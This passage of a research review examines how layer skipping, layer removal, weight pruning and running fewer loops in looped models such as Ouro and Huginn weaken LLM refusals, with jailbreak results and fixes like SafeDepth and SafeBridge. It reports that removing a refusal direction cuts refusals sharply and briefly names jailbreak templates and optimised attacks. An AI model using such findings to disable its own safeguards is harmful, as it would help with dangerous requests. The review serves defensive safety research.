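| LaCo | 41.67% | 62.94% | 46.40% | 88.54% | 2.58% |
| ShortGPT | 60.42% | 87.00% | 76.80% | 97.92% | 2.05% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, all layers | 52.08% | 38.25% | 4.00% | 0.00% | 70.74% |
| Router-Tuning, whole layers | 72.92% | 63.94% | 1.60% | 2.08% | 72.02% |
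| Router-Tuning, attention | 67.71% | 42.88% | 1.60% | 27.08% | 41.17% |
| Router-Tuning, feed-forward | 69.79% | 51.50% | 10.80% | 3.12% | 73.46% |

FlexiDepth gives the clearest result on Llama. It rarely loops and keeps most of the model's arithmetic, yet it gives unsafe answers to five times as many WildJailbreak prompts as the full model. Judging by the percentages, there were only 96 of these prompts, so unsafe answers rose from 8 to 40. There seem to be 1,600 human jailbreaks, and the increase on those is even larger.

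The results for ShortGPT and LaCo are harder to interpret because both methods left Llama close to useless. Nearly all of its answers loop, and it solves only about 2% of the maths problems, so broken text may have inflated the counts of both unsafe answers and false refusals. With DiffSkip, answers loop almost as often, but the model still solves 63% of the maths problems, presumably because it reaches the answer before it starts repeating itself.

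Router-Tuning should be judged against the full Qwen model, which already gives unsafe answers to about half of the WildJailbreak prompts. The version that skips whole layers is the most worrying model in the table. It solves as many maths problems as the full model and almost never loops, but it gives unsafe answers to 81.13% of plain HarmBench requests, with no jailbreak, compared with 4.40% for the full model. An operator who tested only its arithmetic would not see that it had mostly stopped refusing. It did lose other abilities, as its MMLU score fell from 73.57% to 55.54%. Training the router may also have contributed to the loss of refusals.

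### Removing layers from small models

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, used Block Influence to choose which layers to remove from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They tested each model on 100 unsafe and 100 harmless XSTest prompts. The models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe prompts before the layers were removed and 29% to 51% afterwards.

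Dhoka and colleagues combine the two kinds of prompt in a balanced score. If u is the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and v the refusal rate on harmless ones, then

score = (u + (1 − v)) / 2, so refusal gap = u − v = 2 × score − 1.

The table uses this to convert their scores into approximate refusal gaps.

| Model | Layers removed | Refusal gap, before | Refusal gap, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
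|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 of 16 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 47% | 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 48% | 0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 39% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2 of 16 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 62% | 1% |

Without just two of its layers, Llama lost more than half of its refusal gap and nearly all of its arithmetic ability. All four models also lost almost all of their ability to call software functions correctly, which an email assistant would need to search an inbox or send a reply. The researchers identified refusals by matching phrases and didn't check whether the other answers were harmful. Models this badly damaged may often have failed to help with the unsafe requests they no longer refused.

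Further training restored refusals much more easily than arithmetic. Dhoka and colleagues trained the shortened models on one million tokens of the full models' answers, split equally among six kinds of data, one of which included refusals. The balanced score returned to 96–104% of its original value, but the GSM8K score returned to only 15–38%.

The content of the training data also affects which requests a model refuses. The full Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After this training with the refusal data left out, the shortened model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. The refusal gap is almost the same (0.46 and 0.44), but the shortened model refused far fewer unsafe prompts.

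### When the skipped layers matter

*SafeDepth* next examined which of FlexiDepth's skipped layers cause the loss of safety. A language model first processes the prompt and then writes the answer. The researchers made FlexiDepth run every layer during one or both of these phases, without changing its weights.

| Where all layers run | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Unsafe answers, HarmBench | Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | False refusals, XSTest |
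|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither phase (FlexiDepth as trained) | 41.67% | 11.9% | 1.6% | 12.0% |
| Prompt only | 9.6% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 27.6% |
| Answer only | 36.4% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Both phases | 7.6% | 5.0% | 0.6% | 7.2% |

Running all the layers on the prompt restored most of the lost safety, while running them only for the answer barely helped. This fits Wen and colleagues' patching experiments, in which changing the state of a single prompt token could flip the whole answer. It also suggests that a model could compromise by reading the prompt at full depth and skipping layers only while writing. But this combination refused 27.6% of the harmless XSTest questions, so the answer phase also affects the balance between safety and over-refusal.

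The WildJailbreak percentages in the first row are consistent with a sample of 96 prompts, while those in the rows below are consistent with 250. Small differences between the first row and the others therefore mean little, but the change of sample is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one from 41.67% to 9.6%.

The researchers also restored one layer at a time. Running layer 18 or layer 20 on the prompt reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced it only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. Running layer 18 only during the answer also had no effect. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 32 prompts, in which case the best layers would have reduced the number of unsafe answers from 16 to 7. Since the researchers tried 16 layers in each phase, the exact ranking could easily change with new prompts.

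*SafeDepth* concludes that restoring some layers can also make answers less safe. Restoring all the layers during the answer raised the unsafe rate from 11.9% to 13.2% on HarmBench and from 1.6% to 2.2% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests. This is weak evidence, since each increase is probably only about two answers. The paper better supports its finding that the benefit of restoring a layer depends heavily on which layer it is, so the number of layers a model runs doesn't determine how safe it is.

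The last of the four findings concerns recognition and refusal. A probe at layer 16 could separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 received a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 had classified them as harmful. Refusal could depend on one later layer. In six cases, skipping a single layer turned a refusal into harmful help, as in the fake news example, and in one case restoring a skipped layer turned harmful help into a refusal. In another 170 cases the model kept refusing, perhaps partly because later layers made up for the missing one.

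The researchers also copied the last token's state at layer 16 from a harmful prompt's run into a harmless one. The harmless prompt asked for a tutorial on finding and repairing login vulnerabilities, and the harmful one asked how to exploit them. The model's reply began with a refusal to provide tutorials, but went on to outline how developers could repair the vulnerabilities. Copying a random vector of the same length didn't produce the refusal. This is a single example, but it suggests that a state can push a model towards refusing without changing how the model interprets the task.

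### Training a router to skip layers safely

*SafeDepth* describes a system of the same name that tries to learn which layers Llama 3 8B needs to refuse requests. The system leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds two small components.

The first is a router that chooses whether to run or skip each layer for each token, based on the hidden state, the layer's number and whether the model is processing the prompt or generating the answer.

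The second is an adapter that stands in for a skipped layer:

h(l+1) = h(l) + U σ(D norm(h(l))).

The matrix D compresses the token's vector into a shorter one, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and U expands the result back to full length. The researchers first train each adapter to approximate the output of the layer it replaces. When the model skips a layer, it still computes that layer's keys and values, so the KV cache has no gaps.

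Training the router then takes two phases. In Phase I, the router and adapters learn to reproduce the full model's predictions while running as few layers as possible, with no reward for safe answers.

Phase II looks for decisions that made an answer unsafe:

1. Take a harmful request that the model answered. Change the router's decision at one layer for every prompt token, and generate the answer again.
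2. If the new answer is safe, restore the original decisions and try changing that layer for one token at a time.
3. Keep any change that produces a safe and coherent answer. If no single change works, try small groups of changes.
4. Train the router to prefer the changes that worked, while checking that harmless requests still get useful answers.

The changes can go in either direction, so the search may add a layer or leave one out. The main part of the Phase II loss is

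−log(sum of e^score over successful changes / sum of e^score over all changes tested),

where score is the router's preference for a change. If two of ten tested changes work and all ten have equal scores, the loss is −log(0.2), or about 1.6. Training reduces it by raising the scores of those two. Once the router has learned these preferences, the model needs no search or safety judge while it is running.

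| Test | All layers | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% | 30.21% |
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench | 3.77% | 11.95% | 5.72% |
| Unsafe answers, human jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% | 25.25% |
| Unsafe answers, JailbreakBench attacks | 4.50% | 41.00% | 21.00% |
| Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | 0.32% | 1.60% | 0.92% |
| False refusals, XSTest | 4.40% | 12.00% | 4.00% |
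| False refusals, WildJailbreak | 21.88% | 5.47% | 8.59% |
| GSM8K | 70.36% | 65.66% | 66.64% |
| MMLU | 66.95% | 65.52% | 58.79% |
| MBPP+ (writing code) | 55.29% | 44.71% | 50.11% |

SafeDepth improves on FlexiDepth. It more than halves the rate of unsafe answers to human jailbreaks, a kind of prompt absent from its training data, and makes fewer false refusals on XSTest. The gain on WildJailbreak is less certain. If there were 96 prompts, SafeDepth gave 29 unsafe answers and FlexiDepth gave 40, a difference that could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.13). SafeDepth also scores about eight points lower on MMLU than the full model.

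Even with a router trained for safety, the layer-skipping model is less safe than the full model on all five sets of harmful requests. Part of the difference on WildJailbreak comes from the full model being more cautious, since it also refuses many more of the harmless prompts there. If every safe answer is counted as a refusal, the refusal gap is roughly 0.70 for the full model, 0.61 for SafeDepth and 0.53 for FlexiDepth. By this measure, skipping layers also made the model worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

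A few signs suggest that leaving out layers can prevent harm. In two examples the researchers selected, the full model gave an unsafe answer and SafeDepth did not. One prompt asked for a fake testimonial for a skincare product, and the other used a crime novel as a pretext for planning a disappearance. The examples don't show which skipped layers made the difference, or whether the adapters did. The overall rates suggest that the reverse, where only SafeDepth gives an unsafe answer, is more common.

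The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributes. Without Phase II, unsafe answers on WildJailbreak rose to 46.80% and false refusals on XSTest to 15.20%, while GSM8K was slightly higher, at 67.78%. So a router trained only to preserve the model's predictions kept its arithmetic but not its safety. Without the adapters, GSM8K fell to 4.02%, and without the keys and values it fell to 0.83%. (The WildJailbreak rates for these reduced versions fit 250 prompts rather than 96, so their comparison with the complete system is approximate.)

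Skipping layers didn't always save computation. SafeDepth used about 30% fewer operations than the full model on GSM8K, but about 35% more on WildJailbreak because its answers there were twice as long on average. Refusals are usually short, so a model that refuses less often can use more computation overall even if it uses less per token.

### Removing weights instead of layers

Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero, but the model still runs every layer. Its effects on safety are mixed. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that removing the least important 20% of attention weights made Llama 2 7B chat refuse more jailbreaks, but removing 30% made it refuse fewer than before, and Mistral 7B gained almost nothing at any level. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) tested a general-purpose method at a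 30% pruning ratio, and Llama 2 refused 38% of jailbreak prompts. Protecting the parts most active on harmful prompts raised this to 57%. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, targeted weights linked to unsafe answers. This cut Mistral 7B's unsafe answers from 22.8% to 1.17% but raised its false refusals from 22.7% to 46.0%. Broken text can also distort these results, so *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts coherent refusals separately from incoherent failures.

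Targeted pruning also gives some evidence on whether a model can lose the ability to help with harm while keeping its ordinary skills. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, estimated how much each weight contributes to harmful answers. Their score is

weight × slope of the loss on a harmful answer with respect to that weight.

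A strongly negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

Removing about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. In an 8-billion-parameter model, that is roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights, whereas a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B has more than 200 million. The models kept most of their general ability but followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. Removing weights that the researchers found using only malware requests also affected hate speech and other kinds of harm.

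Writing malware may therefore depend partly on weights that ordinary programming does not need, at least in models with safety training. The separation was much weaker in models without that training. The pruning also did not erase what the models knew, since training on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

Refusals can depend on a small part of the model too, which may be why they are so easy to damage. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) train a model while gradually removing the neurons that refusals rely on, so that it has to learn to refuse using other parts. The resulting models withstood pruning attacks much better and resisted a broad range of ordinary jailbreaks. Removing random layers during the same kind of training might produce a model that still refuses when it runs fewer layers, but the researchers worked with neurons rather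 than layers.

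## Running fewer loops in models that reuse their layers

Skipping or removing layers gives the remaining layers hidden states unlike those they received in training. Recurrent-depth models largely avoid this problem because their developers train them to produce text after different numbers of loops. An operator can run fewer loops without changing any weights and often still get fluent answers. But when small looped models ran half their loops, they kept most of their maths ability and helped with several times as many harmful requests.

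### How the loops work

Each loop of a recurrent-depth model updates the hidden state in the same way:

h(k+1) = f(h(k), x),

where h(k) is the state after k loops, f is the block and x is the input text. The output step then turns the last state into a prediction. Running two loops instead of four just means applying the output step to h(2) instead of h(4).

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of these models that loop through their whole stack. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48. Both normally run four loops, so each token passes through 96 or 192 layers in total. Each size also has a "Thinking" version with extra training on written reasoning.

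Huginn, the model that Geiping and colleagues built, has two layers before its loop, four inside it and two after. A token passes through 132 layers with 32 loops, the average number in training, and 20 layers with four loops.

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* that Ouro and Huginn also take in the text differently. Ouro takes it in once, as h(0), so the formula doesn't use x after that. Huginn starts from random numbers and receives the text again at every loop.

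During pre-training, Ouro learns to reduce

p(1)ℓ(1) + p(2)ℓ(2) + p(3)ℓ(3) + p(4)ℓ(4) − βH(p).

Here ℓ(t) is the error in predicting the next token after t loops, and p(t) is the probability that a small component called the exit gate assigns to stopping after loop t. H(p) is highest when all loops are equally probable, so the last term discourages the gate from always choosing the same loop. As a result, the model learns to make usable predictions after every loop, which ordinary transformers don't learn to do after every layer.

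As *LoopCoder-v2* notes, each extra loop requires another full pass through the block and another set of stored keys and values, so an operator short of time or memory has a good reason to run fewer loops.

### How to compare answers at different depths

Azizi and colleagues tested how running fewer loops affects refusals. They used 260 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, AdvBench and the unsafe part of XSTest, and 200 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench and XSTest. The harmful and harmless prompts in JailbreakBench cover the same topics, so a model can't separate them by subject alone. The researchers used a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, to label whether each answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal, and they also checked for common refusal phrases.

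The main results exclude answers removed by a filter for repetitive text. One removed answer was supposed to explain how to get around plagiarism software. The classifier had marked it as harmful help, although it mostly repeated the word "bypassing" and then a fragment of a web address. Wherever the filter kept at least 85% of the answers, it changed harmful compliance by no more than 0.056.

Changing the number of loops can also change how long an answer is, or whether a reasoning model reaches an answer at all. The researchers therefore measured the effect in four ways:

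1. Let the model write up to a fixed number of tokens.
2. Limit its reasoning, then make it answer, and judge only the answer.
3. Cut all of a prompt's answers to the length of the shortest one it received at any depth.
4. Generate nothing, and compare the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with the probability of a fixed refusal.

With two or more loops, the first three methods gave refusal gaps within 0.035 of each other before filtering. With one loop, the gaps differed by up to 0.156 because more of the text was broken.

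### Harmful compliance at fewer loops

The table gives results from the first method, after filtering. The last column is the share of answers to harmful prompts that the filter kept.

| Model | Loops | GSM8K | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 0.433 | +0.264 | 0.270 | 0.585 |
| | 2 | 0.700 | +0.565 | 0.236 | 0.881 |
| | 4 | 0.783 | +0.737 | 0.079 | 0.923 |
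| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.308 | +0.133 | 0.622 | 0.377 |
| | 2 | 0.692 | +0.644 | 0.205 | 0.992 |
| | 4 | 0.775 | +0.827 | 0.038 | 1.000 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 0.517 | +0.463 | 0.344 | 0.962 |
| | 2 | 0.783 | +0.801 | 0.054 | 1.000 |
| | 4 | 0.800 | +0.834 | 0.035 | 1.000 |

Ouro-1.4B-Thinking with two loops is the most worrying case. It kept 89% of its accuracy on GSM8K, and almost none of its text was broken, but it helped with 53 of 258 harmful requests, up from 10 of 260. An operator who tested only maths would probably consider two loops a good trade-off.

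The larger Thinking model lost very little when it ran half its loops. With one loop, its harmful compliance rose nearly tenfold, but its maths score also fell by more than a third, which an ordinary test would reveal. The argument that benchmarks hide the damage therefore depends on the two smaller models. At three loops, the two Thinking models were almost as safe as at four, but Ouro-1.4B's harmful compliance rose from 0.079 to 0.117.

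The size of the increase depends on how tokens are sampled and which classifier is used. When Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's tokens were sampled with some randomness instead of always being the most likely ones, its harmful compliance rate with two loops was about three times the full-depth rate, rather than five times. A larger version of the safety classifier classified fewer answers as harmful at every depth. With this classifier, the harmful compliance rate for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking with one loop was 0.204 instead of 0.344. But harmful compliance was still far higher with one loop than with four.

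Some of the harmful answers wouldn't help anyone much. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking refused to explain how to commit insider trading when it ran four loops. When it ran only one, it wrote in its reasoning that insider trading is illegal, then gave a three-step outline and told the user not to follow it. Almost everything in the outline would be familiar to a newspaper reader.

Zhu and colleagues measured safety against the number of loops when they released Ouro, although Azizi and colleagues later wrote that no earlier work had done so. Zhu and colleagues' models gave less harmful answers to 330 harmful prompts as the number of loops rose from one to eight, even though the models had been trained with only four. Azizi and colleagues added harmless prompts, a filter for broken text and a test of what changes inside the model.

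### Recognising harm without refusing

Probes on the models' states after just one loop could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the AUROC was 0.967 after one loop, compared with 0.986 after four. The one-loop AUROC was 0.960 for Ouro-1.4B and 0.982 for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking.

One loop of Ouro is already 24 or 48 layers, and probes on ordinary models often detect harmful prompts within the first dozen, so this result is less surprising than it seems. It still rules out the simplest explanation for the missing refusals, that the shallow model has no information about harm.

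Zhu and colleagues had suggested something closer to that explanation. They reduced Ouro's hidden states to two dimensions and saw harmful and harmless prompts move apart as the number of loops rose, with most of the unsafe answers near the boundary. Both observations can be right, because a two-dimensional plot keeps only the largest differences between states, while a probe can find a small difference that the output step barely uses.

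To study the link between recognition and refusal, Azizi and colleagues calculated a refusal direction after each loop by taking the average difference between the model's states for prompts it refused and prompts it answered. They compared each direction with the one from the last loop using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. After one loop, the similarity was 0.412 for Ouro-1.4B, 0.486 for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.842 for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking. The early state in the two 1.4B models therefore held the information about harm mostly along other directions.

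The researchers also changed the states to see whether refusals depended on this direction. Removing it at full depth cut Ouro-1.4B's refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 13%. The other two models still refused 75% and 89%, so the direction can't be the only source of their refusals. Adding it back after one loop helped Ouro-1.4B-Thinking distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, raising its refusal gap from −0.170 to +0.220. A random change of the same size raised the gap only to −0.050. In the other two models, adding the direction increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts by similar amounts.

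The researchers think the larger model keeps more of its refusals because its refusal direction settles earlier. That fits the data, but there are only three models, and the larger one has twice as many layers in each loop. Zhu and colleagues made its 48 layers by duplicating the smaller model's 24 partway through training. One loop of the larger model therefore runs as many layers as two loops of the smaller. After two loops, the smaller models' similarities were 0.801 and 0.910.

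The text-free measurement gives more mixed support. For each prompt it calculates

margin = log p(complying sentence) − log p(refusal).

The researchers then measured how much this margin changed from four loops to one, and subtracted the change on harmless prompts from the change on harmful ones. A positive result means the model shifted towards compliance specifically on harmful requests. The result was +0.303 for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking (95% interval 0.214 to 0.391) and +0.246 for Ouro-1.4B (0.160 to 0.332). Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect, at −0.020 (−0.065 to 0.026).

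By the same calculation, the ordinary model Qwen3-1.7B scored +0.877 with a quarter of its layers, although it was producing nonsense. The calculation doesn't require generating text, which avoids some problems with judging broken answers, but it can still make a badly damaged model look more willing to comply.

### Why an ordinary model loses its abilities in a different order

With a quarter of its layers, Qwen3-1.7B neither gave helpful answers nor refused selectively, and the judge labelled one long string of word fragments a refusal. Comparing looped models with a model in that state is not very informative, so Azizi and colleagues also removed only one or two layers from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

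The table shows the shares of the full-depth maths score and refusal gap that each model kept. The difference is the refusal share minus the maths share, with a 95% interval.

| Model | What ran | Maths kept | Refusal gap kept | Difference | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 of 4 loops | 0.398 | 0.161 | −0.237 (−0.430 to −0.046) | 0.377 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 of 4 loops | 0.553 | 0.359 | −0.194 (−0.406 to +0.017) | 0.585 |
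| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 of 4 loops | 0.646 | 0.555 | −0.090 (−0.250 to +0.072) | 0.962 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27 of 28 layers | 0.864 | 0.975 | +0.111 (−0.074 to +0.286) | 0.981 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26 of 28 layers | 0.625 | 0.894 | +0.269 (+0.075 to +0.468) | 0.350 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 28 layers | 0.513 | 0.809 | +0.297 (+0.062 to +0.568) | 0.723 |

The looped models lost a larger share of their refusal gap than of their maths performance, while the ordinary models did the reverse. However, three of the six intervals include zero, and only one looped model clearly lost more of its refusal gap than of its maths performance. That result comes from a setting where the filter discarded most answers. The refusal figures for Qwen3-1.7B with 26 layers have the same weakness, because they cover only about a third of the answers.

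The most likely reason for the reversal is that Ouro's pre-training rewards good predictions after every loop. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in Ouro and two of the other looped models they studied, the first loop predicted 76–89% of an answer's tokens, and later loops didn't change them. Such a model can write fluently after one or two loops. But a refusal depends heavily on its first few words, which may be among the tokens that later loops change.

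In an ordinary model, maths probably degrades before refusal does because a solution needs many correct tokens in a row, whereas a refusal can be a short stock phrase that the model can still produce when badly damaged.

If this is right, refusals would become fragile under any training that preserves ordinary predictions at reduced depth but not refusals, whether or not the model loops. This is supported by FlexiDepth, where an ordinary Llama model trained to skip layers kept most of its arithmetic ability but became much less safe. Azizi and colleagues' claim that refusal is the last thing an ordinary model loses therefore seems too general.

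They also say that safety training takes place at one depth and doesn't carry over to others. That describes their own experiments, but it may not describe how the released Ouro models learned to refuse. Zhu and colleagues list maths, code, science and chat as the fine-tuning data for the Thinking models, with no separate safety category. The refusals might have come from examples in the chat data, or from earlier training that covered every loop. In that case, a single loop may not provide enough computation to learn a good refusal rule from the same data.

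### Evidence that fewer loops can help

In tests by Azizi and colleagues, a strong jailbreak raised harmful compliance more than running fewer loops did, and combining the two raised it a little further. They tried three standard jailbreak templates, one of which asks the model to write as a character without morals. With four loops, this template raised Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's harmful compliance from 0.080 to 0.717. Running one loop without the template raised it to 0.447, and doing both raised it to 0.830.

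Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, got the opposite result with attacks that search for a successful prompt. They used GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to build attacks against Ouro at each of four loop counts, then tested every attack at all four. The table gives the share of answers that a classifier judged harmful, averaged over four collections of harmful requests.

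| Model | Prompts | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Plain requests | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| | Jailbreaks | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B | Plain requests | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| | Jailbreaks | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

Jailbreaks worked about half as often on Ouro-1.4B with one loop as with four. Weak answers probably explain part of this, because the classifier doesn't count vague or very short help. The researchers measured the models' ordinary abilities only at four loops, but in the other study, Ouro-1.4B with one loop solved fewer than half of the maths problems and often wrote repetitive text.

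The two-loop results are harder to dismiss, because Ouro-1.4B was still fairly capable and jailbreaks succeeded 12 points less often than at full depth. But plain harmful requests succeeded 15 points more often. For Ouro-2.6B, halving the number of loops made almost no difference to jailbreaks.

The two studies may disagree because an optimised attack can overcome most refusals even at full depth. Once the model no longer refuses, the result depends mainly on whether it can write a good answer, which extra loops help it do. With plain requests, the extra loops also help the model refuse.

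Another argument for running fewer loops is that it leaves less room for hidden reasoning. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) found that extra loops can make written reasoning less useful to a monitor in some stress tests, but they found no evidence that looped models are generally harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

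### Choosing the number of loops for each request

An operator might hope to save computation on most requests and run every loop on the dangerous ones. Ouro's exit gate already chooses when to stop. After each loop t it produces a probability λ(t), and the model stops once

1 − (1 − λ(1))(1 − λ(2)) … (1 − λ(t))

reaches a threshold. If λ(1) is 0.3 and λ(2) is 0.5, the total is 0.3 after the first loop and 0.65 after the second, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model would run two loops.

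Zhu and colleagues suggest that this threshold could also control how strict the model is about safety. But they train the gate to continue when another loop would noticeably improve the next-token prediction, a goal unrelated to harm. Azizi and colleagues found that the average number of loops on harmful and harmless prompts never differed by more than 0.058.

They conclude that the exit rule doesn't protect the model, but one of their results is an exception. At its lowest threshold, the gate used 46% of Ouro-1.4B's full computation and kept a refusal gap of +0.703, almost the same as the +0.712 at full depth. They estimate that a fixed number of loops with the same average computation would give +0.466. (These figures are from before filtering.) The gate may have run more loops on the tokens that needed them, even though it ran the same number on both kinds of prompt. It gave no such advantage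 in the other two models, where its refusal gap was between 0.042 below and 0.024 above the fixed-depth estimate.

The researchers then calculated how much better the results could be with a perfect choice of loop count for each prompt. They looked at each prompt's results at every depth and picked the smallest number of loops that produced the right behaviour. Ouro-1.4B's refusal gap rose to 0.896 with an average of only 1.52 loops. This overstates what is possible, because each prompt gets up to four chances to succeed and some successes would be luck.

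A more realistic chooser would use one depth for all harmful prompts and another for all harmless ones. Even with every prompt labeled correctly, this did little better than giving every prompt the same depth, and sometimes did worse. The difference in Ouro-1.4B's refusal gap ranged from −0.060 to +0.111.

The earlier table suggests that this is because the model needs enough loops both to refuse harmful prompts and to avoid refusing harmless ones by mistake. With one loop, Ouro-1.4B refused 40% of harmless prompts, compared with 15% at full depth, so saving loops on harmless requests leads to more mistaken refusals. An operator who already had a perfect detector of harmful requests could more simply refuse them outright.

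### Safety training at random depths

Changing the training worked better. Azizi and colleagues trained small sets of added weights for Ouro-1.4B on 1,200 harmful prompts with refusals, 600 ordinary instructions and 600 worked maths problems. The standard method reduces ℓ(4), the error after the last loop. Their alternative picks a number of loops t at random for each example and reduces ℓ(t). On average, this is the same as reducing

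(ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + ℓ(3) + ℓ(4)) / 4.

| Training | Loops | Refusal gap | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful compliance | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1 | +0.264 | 0.400 | 0.270 | 0.433 |
| | 2 | +0.565 | 0.151 | 0.236 | 0.700 |
| | 4 | +0.737 | 0.150 | 0.079 | 0.783 |
| Last loop only | 1 | +0.118 | 0.865 | 0.009 | 0.317 |
| | 2 | +0.539 | 0.449 | 0.012 | 0.617 |
| | 4 | +0.741 | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.800 |
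| Random loops | 1 | +0.399 | 0.585 | 0.008 | 0.300 |
| | 2 | +0.701 | 0.275 | 0.012 | 0.667 |
| | 4 | +0.797 | 0.176 | 0.015 | 0.783 |

Both kinds of training almost eliminated compliance with harmful requests when the model ran one loop. The standard method did so by making the model refuse nearly everything, and its refusal gap ended up lower than before training. Random-depth training raised the gap to +0.399, but the model still refused 58.5% of harmless requests and solved only 30% of the maths problems, so hardly anyone would want to use it with one loop.

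Running two loops looks more practical. Harmful compliance fell from 0.236 to 0.012, and the maths score fell from 0.700 to 0.667, but the model refused 27.5% of harmless prompts, up from 15.1%.

The researchers repeated both methods with three random seeds. With one loop, random-depth training always gave a larger refusal gap, averaging +0.430 compared with +0.066 for the other method. With two loops, its average gap was also larger (+0.693 compared with +0.614), but the ranges overlapped. At full depth, the models trained this way had an average maths score of 0.750, slightly below the original model's 0.783. The test had only 120 problems, so that difference is too small to show a real loss.

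They then applied the same methods to Huginn, which refused too little as released to be a useful test.

| Loops | Refusal gap, last loop only | Harmful compliance, last loop only | Refusal gap, random loops | Harmful compliance, random loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.194 | 0.194 | +0.003 | 0.008 |
| 2 | −0.050 | 0.432 | +0.119 | 0.027 |
| 4 | +0.453 | 0.194 | +0.379 | 0.040 |
| 8 | +0.523 | 0.040 | +0.458 | 0.027 |
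| 32 | +0.570 | 0.031 | +0.532 | 0.019 |

With standard training, Huginn was nearly as safe with eight loops as with 32, but its harmful compliance was six times higher with four. Random-depth training kept compliance at or below 0.040 at every depth. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts was less encouraging. With one loop it was practically zero, so the model avoided harm without distinguishing between them. With four or more loops, random-depth training gave a smaller gap than standard training, so some of its extra safety came from refusing more harmless requests. The researchers give no maths scores for Huginn, so it isn't clear how useful it would be with four loops.

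Wang and colleagues found no benefit from a related idea, averaging the training loss over all four loops of Ouro-1.4B. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The model's overall jailbreak success rate was 21.9%, compared with 21.1% when they applied the loss only to the last loop.

Picking loops at random and averaging over them are equivalent, and the reported results for the two are consistent. On Ouro, random-depth training didn't reduce harmful compliance any further than standard training either. It did reduce false refusals, but Wang and colleagues don't report those for the averaged version.

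Their own method, SafeBridge, lets each loop behave slightly differently. In loops two to four, it changes each layer's output to

output × (1 + tanh(a)) + b,

where a and b are trained separately for each layer and loop. The factor in brackets always stays between 0 and 2. SafeBridge also passes the state from the second loop directly to later ones, because that loop seemed safer, and its training puts extra weight on whichever loop is currently doing worst. The table compares it with DPO on the last loop. False refusals are on harmless XSTest prompts.

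| Ouro-1.4B | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, jailbreak success | 19.2% | 2.7% | 26.9% | 35.4% |
| DPO, false refusals | 3.6% | 63.2% | 21.2% | 1.6% |
| SafeBridge, jailbreak success | 12.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
| SafeBridge, false refusals | 5.6% | 51.6% | 20.8% | 6.0% |

After DPO, far fewer jailbreaks succeed with two loops than with four, but the model also refuses most of the harmless questions. SafeBridge has the same problem with two loops. It works best with all four, where it stops most jailbreaks with few false refusals.

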